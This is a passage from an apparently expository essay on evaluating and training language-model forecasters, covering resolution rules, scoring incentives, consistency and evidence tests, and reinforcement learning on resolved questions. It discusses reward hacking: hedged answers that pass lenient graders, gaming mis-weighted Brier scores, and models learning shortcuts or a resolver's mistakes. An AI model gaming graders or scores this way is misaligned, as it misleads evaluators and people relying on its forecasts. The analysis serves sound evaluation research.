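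A slow source lowers the chance that a question resolves "yes". If an event has a 20% chance of happening within a 31-day month, at a constant rate, and the named source reports everything a week late, only events in the first 24 days can count. The chance of a recorded "yes" is then 1 − 0.8^(24/31), or about 16%. Checking a publication schedule is ordinary diligence, and it matters to anyone who can act only on public information. But near the deadline it replaces judgment about the event. If the event hasn't happened by the start of the last week, the correct forecast is 0%, however likely the event has become.

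### Cancelled questions

Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Annulment usually removes a question from the scores, which changes the best forecast. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of winning on Saturday, a 50% chance of playing without winning, and a 20% chance of having the game postponed by a storm. If a postponement voids the question, the forecaster should report 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. If it counts as "no", the best report is 30%. If the rules split the payout equally between "yes" and "no", an option in UMA's votes, a "yes" contract is worth 40 cents.

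A storm that cancels a match doesn't depend on which team would have won, so the forecaster only has to read the clause and do the arithmetic. Cancellation causes more trouble when it depends on the answer. For example, the chance that inflation has fallen might be 60%, and the statistics office might always publish good figures on time but delay half of the bad ones past the deadline. If the tournament annuls questions without data, then out of 100 questions, 60 resolve "yes", 20 resolve "no" and 20 are annulled. The forecaster scores best by reporting 75%, but the chance that inflation has fallen is still 60%, so a bank that took the report at face value would be misled.

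Sometimes a question's wording doesn't cover what happens. The organizers of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but Polymarket's format allowed only one outcome to be true (*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, 2025). A forecaster who foresaw the shared title would still have had to guess which player Polymarket would recognize.

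### Influencing the answer

A resolver with discretion can be wrong even when the facts are clear. In March 2025, traders bet about $7 million on a Polymarket question about whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues report that someone proposed "yes" before any qualifying agreement existed, others challenged it, and UMA's voters accepted it anyway. To forecast this correctly, a trader had to predict the vote, and knowing about the negotiations would have suggested the wrong answer.

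UMA's vote is final, so there is no independent check on it. Liu and colleagues describe how someone could profit by buying contracts on the losing side once the true outcome is clear, then swinging the vote. At 3 cents each, a million contracts would cost $30,000 and pay $1 million if the buyer succeeded. They propose that voters should stand to lose deposits at least as large as the gain from a wrong answer.

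A forecaster may also be able to influence the event. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) briefly notes that Ebola forecasts can change the response to an outbreak, so the most accurate forecast may not be the one that saves the most lives. The Brier score creates an incentive to use this influence. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is highest, and therefore worst, at 50%. If she can raise an event's probability from 60% to 95%, her expected score improves from 0.24 to 0.0475. Lowering the probability to 5% gives the same score. A proper scoring rule gives her a reason to report honestly, but it also rewards her for making the event more predictable.

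Traders can sometimes influence the outcome they are betting on. Manifold's help page encourages this, suggesting that people bet "yes" on their own goals and let others bet "no", as motivation. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will I go to the gym today?", where the person asking needs no forecasting skill to win. Influence is a more serious problem in financial questions, because a contract may depend on an asset's price at a fixed moment, and a trader can try to move that price just beforehand. Liu and colleagues cite a study of this kind of manipulation by David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu.

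False information can move a market too. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 poll from a group called Delphi Analytica that showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Delphi Analytica denied trying to move the market. A fake poll can't change who wins an election, but when a question is resolved by a "consensus of credible reporting", false reports could conceivably change the recorded answer as well as the price.

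### Questions that can close early

A question such as "Will the prime minister leave office this year?" can resolve "yes" on any day, but "no" only at the end of the year. Sempere and Lawsen showed that this asymmetry distorted scores on Good Judgment Open and similar platforms, which averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question was open. If a question planned for a year closed after two weeks, those two weeks counted as much as a full year would have.

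In their example, there is a 10% chance that the event happens at the end of the second week, and otherwise it won't happen all year. A forecaster reports p for two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0. Her expected score is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

The best p is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%. Reporting 74% instead of the 10% she believes improves her expected score from 0.081 to 0.026. If she is wrong, the error is averaged with 50 weeks of perfect forecasts.

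Giving a question that closes after two weeks a weight of 2/52 fixes the problem. Both terms then have the same weight, and the best report is 10% again. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the problem during a US government tournament, but other participants voted against correcting it. Good Judgment's professional superforecasters use a platform with a proper scoring rule.

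Forecasters can make a similar calculation even when the formula has no flaw. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top forecaster on another platform, CSET-Foretell, who was answering a question about antitrust suits against technology companies. He expected many points if the question soon resolved "yes", and said he probably wouldn't care about his score by the time it could resolve "no", years later.

### Wrong resolutions and extreme forecasts

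Some resolutions are simply mistakes. Let e be the chance that the official records the wrong answer, whichever answer is right. An event with a true probability of p then has a recorded probability of

r = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If resolvers record the wrong outcome 3% of the time, an impossible event has a 3% chance of being recorded as "yes", a certain event has a 97% chance, and a 50% event still has a 50% chance.

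Ignoring this barely worsens the expected Brier score, because the true and recorded probabilities differ by at most 0.03 and the penalty is the square of that difference. The effect on the log score is larger. For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, the recorded probability is about 3.1%. Reporting 0.1% gives an expected log score of −0.215, while reporting 3.1% gives −0.138.

Paleka and colleagues analyse a simpler precaution called clamping. The forecaster picks a limit t, raises every forecast below t to t, and lowers every forecast above 1 − t to 1 − t. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and find the best limit by integrating the log score over that range. There is also a shorter route. Clamping gives the same forecast, t, to all events with true probabilities between 0 and t, which average t/2. A shared forecast scores best when it equals the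 group's recorded frequency, so

t = e + (1 − 2e)t/2,

and therefore t = 2e/(1 + 2e). The upper end is a mirror image. At an error rate of 3%, the limit is 5.7%, so the forecaster should never go below 5.7% or above 94.3%.

The average gain is 2e − log(1 + 2e), which is only 0.0017 at that error rate, compared with an average log score of −0.53. Clamping is a crude correction because it treats a 0.1% event and a 5% event alike. Reporting r for every event is the full correction, and it gains 0.0029 on the same assumptions. Both gains would be larger on a set with many near-certain answers, such as an election split into a separate question for each of 30 candidates.

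Paleka and colleagues conclude that wrong labels stop the log score from rewarding true probabilities, which is correct if "true" refers to the probability of the event. But the log score is still proper for the recorded answer, so the best report is the forecaster's honest probability of that answer. For the trade deal, that was 50%.

A forecaster who applies this correction everywhere may score better but be less useful. An engineer who asks how likely a dam is to fail doesn't want an answer raised to 3% to allow for officials' mistakes in resolving questions. The correction also assumes that these mistakes are random and equally common in both directions. But the suit ruling followed a precedent, and knowing that precedent would have helped more than adding a few points to every low forecast.

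### Programs that resolve questions

Researchers increasingly use language models to resolve questions, and the measured error rates vary widely. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an accuracy of 89.3% for GPT-4o and 98.2% for the answers people submit to UMA. The model did poorly on the order of events and on tasks such as counting how often Donald Trump said "steel mill" at a rally.

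Kota had three language models resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions from search results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 83.4%. Always answering "no" would have scored 59%. When the models debated each other first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some models abandoned correct answers after seeing confident wrong ones. Kota used small or older models and gave them one search per question, so stronger systems should do better.

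Bosse and colleagues used a stronger system to resolve 1,499 questions that language models had written. Three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered each question, and one based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9% (range 1.6% to 9.8%). Paleka and colleagues reported an error rate of 1% to 5% in an earlier project that used the search service Perplexity.

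These averages cover questions with very different error rates. In Kota's test, the three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those. On the rest, the weighted vote must have been right only about 71% of the time. A forecaster who applied a single error rate to every question would correct far too much where the models confidently agreed and too little on the rest.

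The mistakes also follow patterns. Three of the 100 questions the expert checked should have been annulled because the required data didn't exist, but the system annulled only one. Bosse and colleagues explain that the Gemini agents tend to accept snippets from Google's search results without checking whether the criteria allow the source. In the trade deal example, someone who always did this would record "yes" whenever the countries signed, and the probability would return to 60%. A model trained on such records could learn to ignore source requirements and then do badly when a careful person resolved the questions.

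Wen and colleagues tested language models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, using only information from before UMA's final decision. The best model agreed with UMA 89.6% of the time, but agreeing with UMA can differ from being right. A model that decided Zelensky had worn a suit would be marked wrong. The researchers also asked four models to predict from the rules alone which questions would be disputed. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that unclear wording isn't decisive in causing disputes, but the result could also mean that the models were poor at spotting it.

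### Vague answers

Some benchmarks ask for a written answer instead of a probability and have a language model compare it with the correct one. A forecaster can then score higher by writing an answer that fits several outcomes. Suppose a governor has a 40% chance of winning a nomination and a senator has a 25% chance. The answer "the governor" is right 40% of the time. "Probably the governor, though the senator could still win" will pass 65% of the time if the grader only checks whether the winner is mentioned. "An experienced politician" might pass 95% of the time if the grader accepts any true description.

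Asking for a confidence level doesn't solve the problem if the Brier score is the only measure. A forecaster who gives each answer its correct chance of passing has an expected score of 0.24 for the governor, 0.2275 for the hedged answer and 0.0475 for the politician. Lower scores are better, so the least informative answer scores best. The grader has to insist on one specific name, especially when developers train a model on the grader's decisions.

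None of these studies found a trained model exploiting resolution wording. Kota, Wen and colleagues, and Bosse and colleagues measured how well models resolve questions, and Sempere and Lawsen wrote about people. Paleka and colleagues believe that their DeBERTa classifier learned shortcuts from the question text, but they didn't test whether it exploited resolution criteria. A model trained on one resolver's records would provide direct evidence if it repeated that resolver's particular mistakes on questions someone else resolved.

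## How can an evaluator tell judgment from shortcuts?

An evaluator who has only probabilities and outcomes can't see how the forecaster arrived at the probabilities. Checking calibration rules out very few shortcuts. Comparing the forecaster with simple reference forecasts rules out more, and the most informative test is to change the evidence the forecaster reads.

### Why calibration isn't enough

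In the papal conclave example, one forecaster gave each of the 100 cardinals a 1% chance. Another gave 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the rest. The first forecaster was better calibrated but had a worse Brier score because, in Murphy's decomposition, the second forecaster's discrimination outweighed her calibration error.

| | 1% for everyone | Five front-runners |
|---|---|---|
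| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Sum of the probabilities | 100% | 97.5% |

She could hardly have avoided that error, because only one person can become pope. The share of her five front-runners who win must be 0% or 20%, so it can't match the 10% she gave each of them. She also fails a simple consistency check, because her probabilities don't add up to 100%.

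Calibration can penalize a useful forecast, a point Paleka and colleagues credit to a 2023 post by Eigil Rischel. They note that it also holds when the questions are unrelated to each other. Poor calibration is still a reason not to take the probabilities at face value, but a forecaster who gives every question the same probability can be well calibrated too.

### Comparison with a constant forecast

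An evaluator should therefore first check whether a forecaster beats a constant forecast at the base rate. Li and colleagues built Resolved Market Forecasting, their question-only test of six language models, around this comparison. Its 3,000 questions cover nine subject areas and come from more than 600,000 that Polymarket had resolved. The table gives each model's results on the later 1,502 questions, where the constant forecast's score of 0.216 implies a base rate of about 32%.

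| Model | Brier score | Gain over the constant | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 | −8% |

The four Claude models' gains are larger than chance would explain, but the larger Qwen model's score was statistically indistinguishable from the constant's. Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to only 1,152 of the questions, so its score covers a smaller set.

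Li and colleagues also compared pairs of models on the questions that both had answered, which removes differences in difficulty. No newer or more expensive Claude model did significantly better than the one it was paired with, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1, by 0.009 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.017). This may reflect the test more than the models, because a more capable model has little extra information to use without news or a search tool.

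The results also don't show how much better a forecaster could have done, because Li and colleagues didn't compare the models with Polymarket's prices. All six models predate the second half of 2026, and the forecasting systems people use can usually search the web. So the study shows only that these four models, given just the question, drew on more than the overall base rate.

A market price is much harder to beat than a constant forecast. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used 500 ForecastBench questions, of which 15% resolved "yes". Saying 15% every time scored 0.127, while the market prices scored 0.074 (lower is better). But a system that matches the market may have found the price and copied it. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving systems the price and measuring how much they improve on it.

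A forecaster can score worse than a constant forecast and still have useful information. Lu and Zhang tested five set-ups of two small language models, with and without news, and all five scored worse than the constant, with scores between 0.159 and 0.250. But the models gave a higher probability to a question that resolved "yes" than to one that resolved "no" 71% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

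The models lost because their probabilities were far too high. One of them, Hermes, had an average forecast of 48% when it could read news, 33 points above the base rate. That gap alone adds 0.33², or 0.109, to its Brier score of 0.226. Subtracting 33 points from every forecast would cut the score to about 0.117, better than the constant. (Raising any negative results to zero would improve it further.)

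### A reference for each kind of question

A single constant forecast is too weak a baseline when a question set mixes questions with different base rates. Suppose half the questions come from a source where 5% resolve "yes" and half from a source where 50% do. Always forecasting the overall base rate of 27.5% scores 0.199. A forecaster who recognizes the source and reports 5% or 50% scores (0.0475 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.149. That is a skill of 25% relative to the constant, even though the forecaster can't tell any question from another within either source.

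The meteorologists Thomas Hamill and Josip Juras warned in 2006 that pooling forecasts from places with different climates can create apparent skill in this way. An evaluator can correct for this by comparing the forecaster with each group's own base rate. The last forecaster in the table also has some insight into the evenly balanced questions. He gives a 70% probability to half of them and 30% to the other half, and is well calibrated.

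| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against one constant | Skill against each source's base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 27.5% | 0.199 | 0 | −34% |
| Knows only the source | 0.149 | 25% | 0 |
| Knows the source and has some insight | 0.129 | 35% | 13% |

The last forecaster looks only somewhat better than the one who knows only the source when both are compared with the single constant. With a separate reference for each source, the whole 13% comes from distinguishing between questions from the same source.

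Li and colleagues used one constant for all nine subjects, so some of the Claude models' skill could come from recognizing the kind of question. They report a discrimination of 0.034 for Opus. Knowing only a question's subject gives a forecaster discrimination equal to the variance of the subjects' base rates, so those rates would need a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points to account for all of Opus's discrimination. Le's figures for Polymarket vary much less, from 31% for politics to 44% for cryptocurrency, so subject alone probably explains only part of the models' advantage. Narrower types of question, such as those about one candidate out of 30, could explain more.

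The models' mistakes were also similar. On questions from mid-2025 onwards, the correlation between two Claude models' squared errors averaged 0.75, compared with 0.53 on questions that resolved before 2025. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were all hedging towards the base rate. But models with the same real knowledge would also make similar mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show that they were using a shortcut.

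The evaluator has to decide how finely to divide the questions. In a very small group, a base rate calculated from the outcomes fits them too closely. With n questions in the group, this multiplies the reference score by (n − 1)/n on average, which makes it look better than it should. For the 14 finance questions in Li and colleagues' later set, the reference would score about 7% better than a forecaster who knew the true base rate. Calculating the base rates from earlier questions avoids this.

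Grouping also removes credit for some real knowledge, such as how rarely swimming records fall, because the reference already includes it. For this reason, Kevin Murphy's nine base rates for ForecastBench are a demanding reference. A system that only ties with them, as two did, may know a good deal about how economic series or chess ratings behave, but it hasn't shown that it can tell one series or player from another.

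### Asking the question and its opposite

The evaluator can learn more by asking extra questions. Pratt and colleagues found PaLM 2's lean towards "no" by asking about the opposite of each event. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, a rule called negation. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this rule and nine others in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One of the others requires the same answer to a reworded question. Another requires that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, equals the probability of both.

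They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning an election, and will trade at those prices. Someone can sell the forecaster both contracts for $1.20 and will owe at most $1. In the researchers' version, the price moves as the trader bets. If p is the forecast for an event and q is the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

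−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, the level at which the researchers counted a failure. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but those forecasts give 0.057 because a ten-point gap matters more near 0% or 100%.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, gave inconsistent answers to a question and its negation in 58% of pairs made from forecasting-platform questions and 52% of pairs made from news questions. It was inconsistent about as often (56% and 53%) when the second question only reworded the first. The model's answers were therefore unstable in general, and negation wasn't a special difficulty.

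Some of that instability may have been random. When Lu and Zhang ran one of their forecasters twice on identical questions, the two probabilities differed by 6 points on average, and 12% of the forecasts crossed 50%. An evaluator should repeat the original question several times before blaming a change on the wording.

Inconsistency shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but consistency isn't evidence of skill. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation check, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, and also passes two of their other checks. Working through all ten rules shows that constant answers of 50% satisfy seven. They fail the rule about A and B, for example, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5.

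Answering 0% to every question satisfies nine of the ten rules and fails only negation. Someone who is certain that nothing will ever change can satisfy all ten, because her answers all describe the same possible future and so can't contradict each other. The checks therefore can't detect the status quo shortcut.

Making a model's forecasts more consistent may not make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but their Brier score and their consistency on other rules didn't reliably improve.

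They also checked whether less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on platform questions but −0.36 on news questions, where less consistent forecasters tended to do better. The rule about A and B tracked accuracy more closely, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Training a model to pass these checks could break the link between consistency and accuracy.

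To measure the direction of models' bias, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) wrote 60 everyday scenarios for *OptimismBench*, such as whether someone passes an exam, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. They defined skew as the sum of the two percentages minus 100. Fourteen models had a positive skew, with GLM-4.7-flash highest at +16.6 and GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative skew. PaLM 2's answers in Pratt and colleagues' experiment would give a skew of about −14, though on different questions.

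Cho and Koshiyama's formula for skew treats success and failure identically, although they call a positive skew optimism. A model that gives 60% to both has a skew of +20, and swapping the labels doesn't change it. Skew therefore measures whether a model gives high probabilities to whatever the question asks about. This is more useful than a measure of optimism to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model leans "yes" or "no". Cho and Koshiyama recognize the problem with the optimism label for GPT-5.4-mini, which overstated the probability of both outcomes.

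Even the largest of these leans affects a Brier score only slightly, though that can be enough to decide a close contest. If the lean comes equally from both wordings, GLM-4.7-flash's answers are about 8 points too high and Sonnet 4.6's about 4 points too low. Errors of that size would add 0.007 to GLM-4.7-flash's Brier score and 0.0015 to Sonnet 4.6's if their average answers would otherwise match the base rate.

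The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so skew does not measure accuracy. It also disappeared when a scenario stated the probability, for example that 25% of applicants get in. A forecaster who looks up a base rate for every question and repeats it would have no skew either.

### Changing the evidence

A forecaster who relies on the question's wording, or always predicts the status quo, gives the same answer whatever is in the news. An evaluator can detect this by keeping the question fixed and changing the evidence.

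Past cases sometimes show how far a forecast should move. Suppose a minister is in trouble, and 5 of 50 ministers in similar trouble left office within a few months. Suppose also that the prime minister had withdrawn support from 7 of the 50, and that 4 of those 7 left, compared with only 1 of the other 43.

| What the forecaster reads | Past cases | Left office | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prime minister | 50 | 5 | 10% |
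| The prime minister has withdrawn support | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| The prime minister has not withdrawn support | 43 | 1 | 2% |

The forecast should stay at 10% after an article about the minister's childhood. A forecaster who says 10% for every minister is perfectly calibrated on these 50 and passes the negation check by saying 90% to the reversed question. But they fail this test because they ignore the news about the prime minister. Using it would improve their Brier score from 0.09 to 0.054.

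The irrelevant article is an important control because adding any news can move a forecast. When Lu and Zhang gave their forecasters five balanced articles on each question's topic, the average probability rose by 3 to 7 points. In ordinary runs, one forecaster gave an average probability of 20% on questions where it found no articles and 46% where it found three to five. The forecasters also readily changed their forecasts in response to false stories, so a large shift doesn't show that a model has judged whether its evidence is reliable.

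Models usually respond to a single clear piece of evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on descriptions of everyday scenes. Each description came with a fixed hypothesis, one sentence that made the hypothesis more likely and one that made it less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In every set-up, the probabilities on average moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points.

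When Jhang introduced the same sentence with "Someone said that", the shift shrank by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the set-ups. Discounting an anonymous report is sensible, but in several of the set-ups this wording also made the models more likely to move the wrong way, which discounting alone wouldn't do. Jhang makes no claim about whether the shifts were the right size, since the scenes came with only a correct direction.

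Cho and Koshiyama tried something similar by adding one sentence, such as whether a company's founder had ten years of experience or none. Forecasts differed by about 21 points between the favourable and unfavourable versions for GPT-5.4, and by 26 for Claude Sonnet. Models did worse when the evidence came in graded steps. The five models tested on this broke the correct order on 27% to 47% of items, giving a lower probability after stronger evidence or the reverse. Random variation could explain some of these reversals, because steps of only a few points will often reverse by chance if a model's answers vary by 6 points between runs.

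Everyday scenes are easier to control than news, but they're very different from forecasting. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) used real Metaculus questions. For each of 1,613 question-and-news pairs, the study asked six small models for a forecast before and after the news, then compared each change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period. The best model moved in the same direction as the crowd 35% of the time. When the models were instead asked whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best result was 49%.

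Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too little to new information, but their method would make almost any forecaster look unresponsive. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't move by less than about 10 percentage points, while the researchers counted even the smallest change in the crowd's forecast as a move. If the crowd went from 60% to 62%, a model that sensibly stayed at 6 counted as wrong. The crowd may also have been reacting to something other than the news item, which the researchers had matched to a user's comment by similarity. And the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the large models of 2026.

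A forecaster can also respond to the news without becoming more accurate. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets that predated each question. The overall figures in the table are averages over the six subject areas, which have 25 questions each.

| Model | All questions, without → with news | Finance | Entertainment |
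|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% → 66% | 56% → 60% | 52% → 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% → 61% | 44% → 56% | 68% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% → 59% | 48% → 52% | 68% → 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% → 63% | 40% → 68% | 64% → 44% |

News changed many answers but had little effect on overall accuracy. The large swings within subjects are weaker evidence than they look, because accuracy measured on 25 questions has a standard error of about 10 points.

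The table uses accuracy because the study's Brier scores are unreliable. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions without news, yet its reported Brier score on them is 0.40. The worst possible score at that accuracy is 0.34, which it would get by saying 50% whenever it was right and being certain whenever it was wrong. Karkar and Chopra may have scored the model's confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes" for some answers.

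Two examples show why news can make forecasts worse. One question asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model correctly answered "no" because such policies are hard to carry out. Given headlines that an increase was likely, it switched to "yes". Another question asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed a correct "yes" to "no".

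On the tariff question, someone who ignored the news and always predicted the status quo would have scored better than the model that read the news. An evidence test therefore can't replace scoring against outcomes, but it can show that a good score didn't come from the question text alone, especially if the score gets worse when the evaluator removes the evidence.

Forecasters can find shortcuts in the evidence too. A model might raise its forecast whenever an article contains the words "withdrawn support", without working out who withdrew it from whom. An evaluator can test for this by adding an article in which the prime minister denies a report that she has withdrawn support from the minister. A model that raises its forecast to 57% after reading the denial is reacting to the phrase.

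## What does a model learn when it is trained on resolved questions?

Several teams now train language models on resolved questions using reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This reinforces anything that improves the score, including shortcuts. A model that jumps to 57% whenever it reads "withdrawn support" may have learned this in training, because on most past questions the phrase would have gone with a resignation.

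### How the training works

The developer picks a question that resolved after the model's original training data ended, and often adds news from before the forecast date. The model answers the question several times, each time writing out some reasoning and a probability. The answers differ because its choice of words is partly random. A program scores each answer against the outcome, usually with the Brier score made negative so that higher is better, and subtracts the average score for that question's answers. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The number of answers per question ranges from four in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) to 32 in *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe from Thinking Machines.

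Suppose a model gives four answers to one question. The table shows each answer's score minus the group average. The last column assumes that 31.6% of such questions resolve "yes", roughly the base rate in Li and colleagues' Polymarket test.

| Answer | If "no" | If "yes" | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.145 | −0.255 | +0.019 |
| 30% | +0.095 | −0.105 | +0.032 |
| 50% | −0.065 | +0.135 | −0.002 |
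| 60% | −0.175 | +0.225 | −0.049 |

Training on a single question most reinforces the most extreme answer on the correct side, but over many questions it most reinforces the answer closest to the base rate. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) note in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that the most common version of this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), applies the same adjustment to every word of an answer. If a bad argument led to the 30% answer, reinforcing that answer also makes the bad argument more likely.

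### What is cheapest to learn

Moving every forecast from 50% to the base rate b improves the Brier score by (0.5 − b)². At b = 0.316 the gain is about 0.034, slightly more than the 0.024 to 0.033 by which the Claude models, given only the question text, beat the best constant forecast.

This gain is also easy to find, because every training question provides evidence for it. Starting from 50%, lowering all forecasts by one percentage point improves the average score by about 0.0036. A fact relevant to one question in a hundred would have to improve the score on those questions by 0.36 to match that.

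Bereket and Leskovec ran an experiment in which base rates were all there was to learn. They made up 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own hidden chance of "yes", and trained a tiny model that saw only the category. With three of the four training methods they tried, the model's probabilities ended up within about half a percentage point of the observed frequencies on average. The experiment shows that outcome rewards can teach a model the base rate for a kind of question, but not how much of a large model's improvement comes from base rates when it also has news to read.

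Even before training on resolved questions, large models' forecasts often reflect the fact that most questions resolve "no". In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Mantic used a rescaled log score on which always predicting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Always predicting 18.8%, the share of "yes" answers in the previous tournament, earned 22.3. The model scored 38.6 before training, already well above that constant forecast, and 45.8 afterwards.

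Mantic also trained a version without its research summaries and modelling tools, and that version gained only 3 points instead of 7. A model can learn a base rate without any research, so the larger gain suggests that training also taught the model to use evidence. But the larger gain could also come from different starting biases in the two versions, or from leakage. The training questions dated from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions from the second quarter of 2025, so the model could have learned about events in the test period from the outcomes of training questions.

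The reward can't separate these explanations because it depends only on the final probability and the outcome. A 30% taken from the base rate gets the same reward as a 30% reached by studying the evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026), a project that hides market prices from the model during training, states that the model's "only paths to reward are research and priors." A prior here is what the model expects before it looks anything up, and the base rate is the simplest one.

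*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a forecaster's shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the part due to missing available evidence. The reporting gap is the part due to giving a probability that doesn't fit the evidence found. Learning the base rate narrows the reporting gap and searching better narrows the information gap, but the reward reflects only the sum of the two gaps.

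An experiment can separate useful learning from learning a base rate. Ye and colleagues trained a model to search a dated news archive and forecast Polymarket events, then tested it on events from after the training period. By having models forecast from evidence that other models had found, they showed that training had improved both the search and the probabilities. Learning a base rate can't improve the search, so the improved search is stronger evidence of useful learning than a better score alone. Some of the improvement in the probabilities could still come from learning a base rate.

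### One outcome per question

The table of four answers also shows a difficulty with learning from outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) illustrates it with the question of whether a die will land on six. The right answer is one in six, but it never earns the best possible reward on any roll, and a forecast of 0% scores better on five rolls out of six.

Saying 0% beats the correct forecast 83% of the time after one roll, but only 16% of the time after ten and 6% after fifty. The correct forecast's average lead reaches two standard errors only after about 80 rolls.

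To measure the effect on training, Levy took school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. In one version, the model's reward depended on the correct answer. In another, the answer was replaced at random, with 100 if the event happened to occur at that chance and 0 otherwise. Levy ran the random version twice with different draws, and one run did nearly as well as training on the correct answers, while the other was closer to a run that rewarded only the format. These results show that luck in the outcomes can determine how much a model learns, but two runs of a small model can't establish how much noise matters in general.

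Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that forecasting has a "simple reward structure". A model can earn higher rewards by moving its forecasts towards 0% or 100%, whether or not its research supports such confidence. Training then gives it little incentive to learn to search or reason well. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, they consider it nearly impossible to get the right answer without sound intermediate steps.

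The argument holds for a single question whose outcome is fixed, but not on average across many questions under a proper scoring rule. If events have a 70% chance of happening, forecasting 100% gives a worse expected Brier score (0.30) than forecasting 70% (0.21). The more confident forecast scores better when the event happens, but the larger penalty when it doesn't outweighs that gain, unless the model can tell which forecasts will be right.

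That leaves two situations in which Lee and colleagues' concern is valid. One is repeated training on the same questions, because the model can memorize the outcomes, and the best forecast for a memorized outcome is 0% or 100%. The other is training on a kind of event with few examples, such as presidential elections, where later questions may not correct the effect of a lucky run. But every question in the training set tests a general habit of overconfidence, so thousands of questions about unrelated events should be enough to discourage it.

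The contrast with mathematics may also be overstated. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science benchmarks, suggests that rewarding final answers teaches models to guess an answer and check it instead of deriving it. This is a conjecture that the paper doesn't test by training a model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu et al. (2026), raises a related suspicion that rewarding a single outcome in forecasting can teach models to write reasoning that merely rationalizes that outcome.

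### How a training method can undo a proper score

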